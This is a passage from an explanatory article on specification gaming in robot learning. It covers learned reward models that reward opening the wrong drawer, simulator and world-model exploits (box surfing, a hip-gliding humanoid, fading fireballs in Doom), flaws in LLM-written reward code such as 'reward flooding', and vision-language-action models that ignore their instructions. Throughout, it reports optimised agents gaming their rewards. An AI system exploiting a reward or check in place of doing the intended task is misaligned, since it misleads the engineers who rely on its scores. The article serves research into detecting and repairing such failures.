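Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to find out what Robometer had missed. With "pick up the cup", average scores for all outcomes fell below .02, so the model did respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, videos of the arm opening the middle drawer averaged .747, while those of it opening the top drawer averaged .602. Robometer recognised drawer opening but not which drawer the instruction specified. The larger RoboReward model made the same error.

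Both models had trained on videos with mismatched instructions, but evidently not on enough close mismatches. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### When optimisation makes a failure more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the starting policy. The size of the departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two policies behave identically. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a particular attempt τ, π(τ) the probability after training, and r(τ) the reward. Training then maximises

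Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one attempt to another. At the maximum, no such move can help, which requires

r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

to have the same value for every attempt. Rearranging gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward. If β is 0.1 and one attempt scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

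When β is large, the optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Let p₀(c) be the original share of attempts with outcome c, r̄(c) their mean reward, and r̄ the mean reward of all attempts. The new share is approximately

p₀(c) × [1 + (r̄(c) − r̄)/β].

An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

For the drawer task, the mean rewards were .61 for wrong-object failures, .64 for successes and .32 for all attempts. It follows that other failures averaged about .18. With β = 2, chosen here to illustrate weak optimisation, the formula gives these shares:

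| Outcome | Original share | Mean reward | Difference from .32 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | +.32 | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | +.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | −.14 | 63.9% |

Robometer scored wrong-object failures slightly lower than successes, but these failures still became more common. Many other failures scored so low that they pulled the overall mean below the score of anything resembling an opened drawer.

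Training went further than this. When Luo and colleagues set β to match the increase in reward that the policies had achieved, the full formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula correctly predicted that both would rise, but it underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures. It only changes how often existing attempts occur, while training can also produce new ones.

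Strong optimisation works differently because the highest-scoring attempts come to dominate. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only a program that selected one of 24 sets of random numbers for the policy to start from. In one run with Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer watching the success rate would have noticed this problem, but the milder failure is harder to detect because the robot is also improving at the task.

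Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 training runs of this kind, which covered two tasks and two reward models. The formula's predictions followed the measured changes closely, with a rank correlation of .89.

### Testing the explanation on a stacking task

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by making predictions before training. In a second simulated task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the red cube, so those were the two outcomes to compare.

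With a decoy that was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements and then ran the training three times in each:

- **Decoy in the favoured position:** wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct ones .55, so the prediction was an increase. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on true success removed them instead.
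- **Target in the favoured position:** correct stacks averaged .73 and wrong ones .52, so the prediction was no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to 88%.
- **Decoy in the favoured position, but blue in half the attempts:** Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Because the policy made one choice of position for both colours, the prediction was that it would learn to prefer the target's position. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

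These results are strong because swapping two cubes reversed the outcome while the robot, task and reward model stayed the same. They also show that the rule depends on choosing the right comparison. With the target in the favoured position, wrong stacks averaged .52 and all attempts averaged .34, so someone who compared wrong stacks with the overall mean, as in the drawer task, would have predicted more wrong stacks. To choose the right comparison, an engineer has to know which behaviours the policy can exchange for one another.

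### A check before training and a repair

The same reasoning gives a test that an engineer can run before any reinforcement learning:

1. Let the starting policy attempt the task a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

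Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can label its own attempts, and a person can label a real robot's attempts by watching the videos. On videos of the real Franka arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of .59, compared with .10 for all attempts, so the check would have revealed the problem.

The check gave the right answer for all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward in the main experiments, and seven of the predictions were made before training. But the nine cases involve only two tasks, and somebody has to think of a failure to label it. The check also cannot detect an exploit that the starting policy never produces, because the formula keeps an attempt with an initial probability of zero at zero, whereas the robot may discover it during real training.

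If the check predicts a problem, training more gently only delays it, because wrong-object failures increased at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but this made the problem worse because the difference ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

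The repair changes the video given to Robometer, the reward model. After each attempt, the simulator goes back to the eight moments that Robometer will score and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original position. It leaves the robot and the named object where they were and renders the images again. If the arm opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt earns little reward for moving it.

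In the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27. Successes still averaged .61. Training on the new score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same results as training on the drawer's true progress. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training.

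Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, badly hurt performance on the drawer task. The starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

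The repair also loses information. If an arm opens the correct drawer but knocks over a vase, the new images show the vase still standing, so the reward cannot penalize the accident. The repair would fail for an instruction such as "clear the table", which doesn't name the objects that should move, because the simulator would put them all back. The method needs a simulator that can restore past states, although the resulting policy can then run on a real robot.

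Where people can supply labels, researchers can also train a small program to recognise success in one task. Luo and colleagues did this for the drawer task with 384 labelled attempts. Training the second starting policy on the program's outputs raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. This approach gives up the main advantage of a general reward model, which should work on a new task without labels.

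The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and the real-robot tests cover only the drawer. Luo and colleagues also tested only single-task policies, not the large general-purpose policies that Liang and colleagues trained with Robometer. It is therefore unclear how often wrong-object failures increase when general-purpose policies learn from the same kind of reward.

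## Training in simulators and learned world models

Most reinforcement learning for robots happens in a simulator, which computes the outcomes that a reward model can then score. Learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than a physical robot can make. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), simulated agents played 132.3 million games of hide-and-seek over 34 hours before they learned the fourth of six strategies. Playing that many ten-second games with real robots would take about 42 years, and someone would have to reset the room after each game.

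*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacles for robot arms: the most stable learning algorithms need many parallel attempts and constant resets. It also notes that most vision-language-action models learn by imitating demonstrations, so it is mainly reinforcement learning that depends on simulators.

The simulator is part of the specification because it encodes the designer's assumptions about what is physically possible. A policy's expected return depends on both the reward and the *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Changing the transition model can change which policy is best, even if the reward stays the same.

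### Impossible moves in hide-and-seek

The agents in the hide-and-seek experiment are spheres that play in two teams among boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers receive the opposite reward. Agents can move, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place.

The first version of the hide-and-seek game had no outer boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the area and added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside it.

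After about 110 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking the ramps at the edge of the play area, where they seemed useless to the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. By 380 million games, the seekers had found one:

1. A seeker brings a box to a locked ramp.
2. It climbs the ramp and moves onto the box.
3. It grabs the box underneath it.
4. It applies a force to itself, and the box moves with it.
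5. It rides the box to the hiders' shelter.

The false assumption was that an agent could propel itself only by pushing against the ground. But the program let agents apply a force to themselves wherever they were. A real robot standing on a box can't drag the box along by holding it, because its grip pulls the box one way while its feet push the box the other way.

The hiders exploited a different flaw by pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The designers had assumed that solid objects could not pass through walls, but the physics engine enforced this only approximately.

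In both cases the reward correctly recorded who was hidden and who was seen, so it was not at fault. The box-surfing flaw was present for hundreds of millions of games before the seekers used it, so a long run of normal behaviour is weak evidence that a simulator has no loopholes.

### A humanoid that moved on its hips

Simulated walking tasks usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time. It also helps learning, because otherwise the robot's thrashing on the floor would count against the good steps it took before it fell. Although the cut-off is there for convenience, it also enforces part of what people mean by walking, which is staying upright.

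Batra and colleagues (2024), whose account Dharna and colleagues include, removed the cut-off while searching for as many different gaits as possible. They classified gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and they thought a share of 0 was impossible. But the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

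The false assumption was that a body has to use its feet to move forward. Unlike box surfing, gliding on the hips doesn't obviously break any law of physics. Whether a real humanoid could do it would depend on floor friction and hip strength. The researchers had removed the requirement to stay upright, which was part of the intended goal but appeared only in the rule for ending an attempt.

### Fireballs in a learned world model

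A designer can also replace the hand-written simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one on 10,000 recordings of random play in a level of the video game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers. A second network predicted the next list and whether the player would die. A small controller then practised entirely inside these predictions, and its score was the number of time steps it survived.

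In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it fade, which cannot happen in the real game. The designers had assumed the network's predictions would hold wherever the controller went, but the controller reached situations unlike those in the recordings, where the predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to find.

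Adding some randomness to the model's predictions helped controllers survive longer in the real game. With the least randomness, the monsters in the model never fired. Controllers survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps survived by moving at random. At the best of the five randomness settings, they survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. Adding more randomness lowered both scores because the model became too difficult to learn from.

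### A circuit that became a radio

Training on physical hardware avoids simulator errors, but it also lets the optimiser use the hardware's surroundings. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The algorithm could connect transistors through a board of programmable switches. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which normally set the timing, to force an unusual solution.

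The score rewarded circuits for producing any measurable output, for a frequency of 25 kHz and for a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had no oscillator and was instead amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an antenna.

Two faults in the specification together allowed this solution. The designers assumed that any signal would come from the circuit itself, and the test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds (50 cycles at 25 kHz), so a signal that was steady for that long could score well. A simulator would have prevented this solution, because nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room.

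### When the model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition of *model exploitation*. Let J_M(π) be the expected return of policy π in the model and J_W(π) its expected return in the real world. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_M(π) > J_M(π′) and J_W(π′) > J_W(π).

Suppose an arm can lift a mug by its rim or by its handle. The model predicts success rates of 90% for the rim and 70% for the handle, but the real rates are 20% and 60%. An optimiser using the model will choose the rim and get the worse result. A model that overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points is also inaccurate, but it isn't exploitable in this way because it still ranks the policies correctly.

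The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable for large sets of policies. Here "large" means that the set includes some policy along with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Imagine making such adjustments. If some adjustment v raises the return in the model and lowers it in the real world, then a small step forwards and a small step backwards produce two policies in opposite orders:

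J_M(π + hv) > J_M(π − hv), but J_W(π + hv) < J_W(π − hv),

where h is a small positive number. The only way to rule out such an adjustment is for the direction of steepest improvement to be the same in the model and in reality, at every policy in the set where there is one. The paper proves that in this case the two agree on the order of all policies. Any other model is exploitable, apart from the trivial case in which every policy has the same return.

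Restricting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies. A matching theorem covers rewards. But the theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. The difference in return may be tiny, and the optimiser may never come across the pair. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions.

Apart from degenerate cases, any finite list of candidate policies has an alternative reward that orders them differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for instance by ranking two of them as equal. This gives some reassurance to a designer who considers only a short list of policies, but the paper shows that the guarantee doesn't carry over to models.

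A cleaning robot illustrates the counterexample. It starts on carpet or tiles with equal probability and earns a point per step for vacuuming carpet or mopping tiles. The list has three policies: always choose the right tool, always choose the wrong one, and always vacuum. No matter how the robot moves between carpet and tiles, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every model therefore gives the same ranking, so no model's ranking can differ from the true one, even harmlessly. Exploitation is also impossible here, so the example disproves the general guarantee without showing that short lists are dangerous. In practice, a team with five candidate policies can try all five on the robot.

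### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks when a model can avoid large ones. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. Let δ measure the model's worst error in predicting the next state, from 0 for perfect predictions to 1 for completely wrong ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, the *safe horizon* is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

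If 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, is at most H, then a policy whose return is more than ε higher than another's in the model cannot have a return more than ε lower than the other's in reality.

For example, with δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, or just over half a second at the 50 milliseconds per step used in the Lego stacking task. With γ = 0.99, rewards count over about 100 steps, so keeping ε = 1 requires a δ of about 0.0001.

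The guarantee is hard to use for a robot because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, and nobody can check every possible grasp. If a model gives one particular grasp a 100% chance of holding, but that grasp always slips in reality, then δ = 1 and H falls to 1 + ε, or two steps in this example. With a longer horizon, the theorem no longer rules out a harmful reversal, though one isn't inevitable.

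### Training robots inside learned world models

World models for robots now generate video. The policy receives an image and outputs a short sequence of movements, the world model predicts the resulting frames, and the last frame becomes the policy's next observation. A separate reward model scores the finished video. The policy can practise this way without moving a real robot, although engineers may pause training to record new attempts on a real robot and update the world model.

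Jiang and colleagues show a typical error, in which the world model generates a successful grasp but the same attempt fails on the robot. They say errors grow because the model builds on its own earlier frames, so small mistakes accumulate, and because the policy, as it changes, makes movements that are rare in the model's training data. Reinforcement learning can then reward the policy for exploiting these errors.

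Even so, several groups have used world models to train policies that work better on real robots. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary world model with one they had trained further to match the recorded real outcomes of the same actions. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a large gain from reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model.

| Study | Real-robot tasks | Success before | Success after |
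|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary model | Four, with a two-armed robot | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, corrected model | The same four | 31.0% | 51.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three, with a Franka arm | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three, with an AgileX Piper arm | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Four | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The first two rows show how much an inaccurate model can hurt a policy's performance. Both policies started from the same point, but the one trained in the ordinary model succeeded in 78 of 200 trials and the other in 102. Jiang and colleagues also reduced the errors by starting many of the imagined attempts close to the moments where the policy tended to fail, so that the model had less to predict, and by updating the model with recordings of the improved policy.

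Liu and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted success. They took a fixed policy for putting a bowl on a plate and moved the bowl outside the range of positions in the world model's training data. In a conventional physics simulator, which served as the reference, success fell from 68% to 0%. The ordinary world model predicted a fall from 60% to 36%, and the corrected one predicted a fall from 64% to 4%. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, but the ordinary model's 36-point error is too large to be due to chance.

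World models can underestimate a policy's success as well as overestimate it. *ViTacWorld* (2026), whose model predicts touch as well as images, compared predicted and real success rates for three versions of a policy on four tasks. The predictions were off by 12.33 points on average and tended to be too low. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also found predictions below the real success rates, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that baseline models often showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.92 to 7.08 points, measured against a physics simulator.

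When choosing between policies, their order matters more than their exact success rates, and learned simulators have often ranked policies well in tests. The Veo simulator correctly ranked eight versions of a policy. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between its scores for eight policies and their scores on a real-world leaderboard. However, *PolaRiS* (2025) judged that open-source video models were not yet reliable enough to evaluate policies in varied scenes, because the model it tested often generated false events when the robot handled objects.

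A world model that ranks finished policies well may still be unsafe to train in. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy trained in a world model is optimised against the model's predictions, which can expose errors that passive tests miss. *DexWAC* (2026), a study of robot hands, reports signs of this in a world model that learned from only 50 recorded attempts per task. The problem was worst when the program generated several possible movements and picked the one with the highest predicted value, because this favours movements whose value the program has overestimated.

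One measurement by Liu and colleagues is more encouraging. They took the actions that a policy had chosen inside the ordinary world model and replayed them in the physics simulator. Over 50 rounds, agreement between the rewards and the simulator's results rose from 63% to 80%, on a measure that gives equal weight to successes and failures. Agreement should have fallen if training had mainly exploited the model, so the policy seems to have improved mostly by doing the task better, although this was a single task and a single training run.

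### What fails on the real robot and what survives

An exploit of simulator physics usually fails visibly on hardware. A real robot that grabbed the box it was standing on would go nowhere. An error in the goal, however, can carry over to hardware because the behaviour it rewards is physically possible. A real arm can flip a brick, and the arms that learned to open the wrong drawer in simulation also opened the wrong drawer on a real cabinet.

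Less dramatic errors in physics also tend to show up as failures. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested policies on matching tasks in a conventional simulator and on a real arm. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. In 57 pairs of attempts, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while the reverse happened in 10. One policy put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but 3 of 9 real ones. Success with real bins was low mainly because the plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

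Engineers have two standard remedies for such differences. *System identification* means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match, for example by weighing the bin and correcting its simulated mass. *Domain randomisation* means varying uncertain properties during training so that the policy has to work across the whole range. The arm would practise with bins of many masses, including light ones.

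Randomisation can also make an exploit score worse than doing the task properly. Suppose an exploit scores 1 point when it works and 0 otherwise, while doing the task properly scores 0.6 on average. In a single simulator where the exploit always works, the optimiser will select it. If it works in only 30% of the randomised versions, it averages 0.3, and doing the task properly becomes the better policy. The randomness in the Doom model had a similar effect.

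Both remedies work only if somebody suspects the right property. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, rooms and number of boxes from game to game, but the rule that let agents push themselves through the air was the same in every game, so box surfing always worked. Measuring the mass and friction of the boxes would not have exposed this rule either. A policy trained with randomisation may also be slower or more cautious than one trained for the bin it will use, because it must cope with every bin.

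Neither remedy corrects a flawed reward. If flipping a brick earns the same reward as grasping it, practising with bricks of many weights and sizes will teach the arm to flip all of them, and the flip will be more likely to work on a real table.

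## Language models as translators

A language model seems well placed to prevent errors in the goal, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean. A current model will answer no if asked whether flipping a brick counts as stacking it. Roboticists use these models as translators in two main ways. In one, a language model writes the reward as code, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to maximise that reward. In the other, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement, and the goal has to come from the demonstrations it learned from.

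### Reward code from Language to Rewards to Eureka

In Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, a language model converted a description of a task into parameters for a reward function, according to the short history in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026). Later that year, Ma and colleagues went further with Eureka, in which GPT-4 wrote the whole reward function. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) notes that GPT-4 received only the source code of the simulated environment and a description of the task, with no example rewards. The process is a loop:

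1. The language model reads the code, which lists the available variables, and the task description.
2. It writes several candidate reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate.
4. The program keeps the best candidate and reports statistics for each part of its reward to the language model.
5. The language model revises the code, and the loop starts again.

Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is a strong result, but it is weak evidence that the rewards capture the intended goal, since hand-written rewards often have faults too. The language model also revises rewards using only numbers about the robot's behaviour, so it can miss problems that those numbers don't measure.

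### A thrown package that counts as delivered

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, show that a benchmark can count a run as a success even when the robot didn't follow its instructions. They told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. With a reward from Eureka, now using GPT-5, the humanoid threw the package to the target. The benchmark counted this as a success because the package ended up in the right place.

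The paper's own method, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), also uses GPT-5 but shows it the results. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, it receives images of the robot's attempts along with the reward values, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes what went wrong. It then rewrites the subtasks and the code where necessary. Each run has five rounds, with four or eight candidate rewards per round.

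In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and pushed it that way. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and added a new term,

b = min(c_left, c_right),

where each c measures one hand's contact with the box. The code multiplies the reward for moving the box by b. A humanoid that pushes with only one hand has b = 0 and earns nothing for the movement, whereas an average of the two hands would still have given it half.

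After a round or two, the humanoid delivered the package every time, but its *alignment*, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the behaviour matches the instruction, was only 0.30. Further rounds raised this to 0.68. Eureka's policy scored 0.28 and the benchmark's hand-written reward 0.08. Over all four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, the gap was much smaller, with RDA at 0.95 and Eureka at 0.87.

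GPT-4.1 assigned these scores from videos, with no human judges. RDA also uses a similar model's visual judgement to choose its rewards, so the scores probably favour it over Eureka, which uses no images.

The package example also shows a language model adding to the goal. The instruction required contact with the box but didn't mention hands, so the robot could have met that requirement by leaning on the box. GPT-5 added that the robot should use both hands. Its code also rewards a box speed close to 0.4, a number that isn't in the instruction. Both additions are sensible, but they are guesses about what the person wanted.

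### Other faults in generated rewards

A generated reward can look reasonable, yet whether it favors finishing the task can depend on whether the attempt continues after success. GPT-5's first reward for plugging in a charger gives points at every step for being near the charger, gripping it and lining it up with the socket, plus 8 points while the charger is fully in. An arm that holds the plug just short of its final position can earn about 6.6 points per step, and an arm that has inserted it can earn up to 14.8. Inserting the plug is clearly better if the attempt continues afterward, but if the attempt ended at insertion, three steps of hovering would earn more. RDA later solved this task, and no other method in the comparison did.

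It had more trouble with a basketball task, in which the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from learning to throw it. The Lego arm that held on to its brick had the same problem.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measured case of reward rising while the task fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for a grid-world agent that must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of these rewards gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point, the most the environment gives for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. The other fault they saw most often was misreading the environment's code, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

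Their fix is to train the agent briefly and look for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. On the key-and-door task, the success rate was 2.3% without any added reward, 58.3% when the language model wrote the reward in a single attempt, and 97.6% with revision.

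Much of this gain may come from the advice in the prompt. Success was 68.6% when the language model received only the numbers, and 87.6% when it also received a fixed list of common mistakes but no diagnosis of its own reward. In a stricter comparison, where the single attempt and the revised version both had the same list and a complete description of the environment, revision had no statistically reliable advantage with any of three language models, including Claude Opus 5. Generated rewards can also reduce success. In a task with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without an added reward and 38.2% with one written in a single attempt.

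The warning rule works only if the measure of success is trustworthy. It would not have flagged the thrown package, because both the reward and the measured success were high in that case.

A language model can narrow the options further by specifying how the movement should look. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboForge, in which GPT-6 Astra writes both a reference motion and a reward for following it. The model can revise either one after viewing the trained robot in simulation. In a user study of 19 tasks on four robots, RoboForge received an average rating of 3.97, compared with 3.60 for a version that never revised the motion and 2.10 for a method modelled on Eureka. RoboForge trains at most three policies per task, whereas the original Eureka searched hundreds of candidate rewards, so the comparison may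 understate Eureka's performance. Some of the failures also reflected a lack of skill rather than specification gaming. In a handstand task, for example, the robot trained with the Eureka-style reward lifted its rear legs but got no further.

### From images and an instruction to movement

A vision-language-action model needs no reward code. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe its usual parts, which work in this order:

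1. A vision network divides the camera image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. A language network does the same for the words of the instruction, and a small network encodes the robot's joint positions.
3. A large network, usually one that has already learned from images and text on the internet, combines all of this.
4. An action network produces the next movement, either by choosing from a fixed set of values or by generating continuous commands, often for several steps at once.
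5. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

Imitation training penalises the model only for departing from the recorded movements. The penalty does not refer to the mug or the shelf, so the goal is present only in how the recordings pair instructions with movements.

### Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

The standard test for these models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. Its test tasks differ from its training tasks only by small shifts in where objects start. In late 2025, two groups checked whether the models were using the instructions.

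In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket and replaced the instruction with "xxx". The robot made almost the same movements as before. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object on the same table, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep picking up the original object.

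Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO's familiar scenes and recorded whether the robot completed the new task or the one it had practised in that scene. They also ran the original tasks with no instruction.

| Model | Original task, with instruction | Original task, no instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
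|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects or several stages, so part of the low success is due to difficulty, but that doesn't explain why the robots completed the old task so often. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object, average success on one group of new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the robots had been going to the familiar object instead of the requested one.

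Newer tests produced similar results. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), two models given an empty instruction still lifted the object from the original task in 90% and 92% of attempts. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a model succeeded in 16.1% of attempts when the layout was familiar but the instruction had changed. Adapting its underlying vision-language model raised its success rate only to 17.9%, and the robot still committed to a wrong target in 68.1% of attempts.

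Performance also depends on which part of the instruction changes. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π₀.₅ on 59 new tasks in unchanged scenes, and its success rate fell from 93.8% to 21.4%. The rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object to pick up, but the model failed all 260 attempts when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

Instructions do affect what the models do, but an instruction can select a memorised task instead of describing a new one. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a test that changed several parts of the instruction at once. In 21 of 30 attempts, the robot performed a different task that it had learned in training. In another test, which changed only the destination, the robot followed the original route in all 30 attempts.

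High scores on reworded instructions can also mislead. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a 91.2% success rate on the part of LIBERO-Plus that rewords the instructions. The rewording keeps the goal the same, so a robot that ignored the instruction could also pass.

### Why imitation can leave the instruction unused

Suppose that every scene o in the training data comes with only one instruction, l(o). Take any policy π(a | o, l) that uses the instruction to choose its action a. Now define a second policy that looks only at the scene and does what the first would do under the usual instruction:

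π′(a | o) = π(a | o, l(o)).

The two policies make the same predictions on every training example, so they receive the same penalty, and training does not favor the one that uses the instruction. They behave differently only when somebody gives an unusual instruction in a familiar scene.

Suppose k tasks are equally common in the same scene, and a robot can complete only one of them per attempt. A policy that sees the scene but not the instruction can then succeed in at most 1/k of attempts on average. One part of the LIBERO benchmark has ten tasks in a single scene, so the limit is 10%. Without instructions, the three models Fang and colleagues tested scored 10.0%, 3.4% and 10.2% there. In another part, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without instructions.

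*LangForce* (2026) tested the explanation more directly by training a model without instructions. This model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

Sharing scenes between tasks doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) proves that once an arm is visibly heading for one target, the training penalty is again the same whether or not the policy uses the instruction. By then the images and the arm's motion reveal the task. If a person changes their mind halfway through, the robot may therefore carry on with the first request.

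Better data help up to a point, as they should if the data are the cause. *CAST* (2025) doubled the success rate in manipulation tests where several actions were plausible by adding training examples that pair familiar scenes with alternative instructions and suitable actions. Hou and Zhao raised success on one new task from 3.75% to 90% by training on demonstrations of it. But when they trained on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks was 28%, and it fell to 4% when they included all 40 original tasks.

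### Failing to follow an instruction is not yet gaming

A robot that picks up the soup when asked for the tomato sauce has failed to follow the instruction, but this isn't specification gaming, because the robot scores zero on the new task and no optimiser has searched for a way to score well on it. The failure is closer to goal misgeneralisation. It still begins with translation loss, because the demonstrations are consistent both with following the instruction and with always picking up the soup at that table.

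Reaching for the familiar object can become gaming if engineers later train the policy with reinforcement learning. A robot that does this often will make many attempts on the wrong object. If the learned reward model also fails to distinguish the object named in the instruction from others, as happened with the cabinet drawers, training will reinforce those attempts.

### The argument that a capable system will know what was meant

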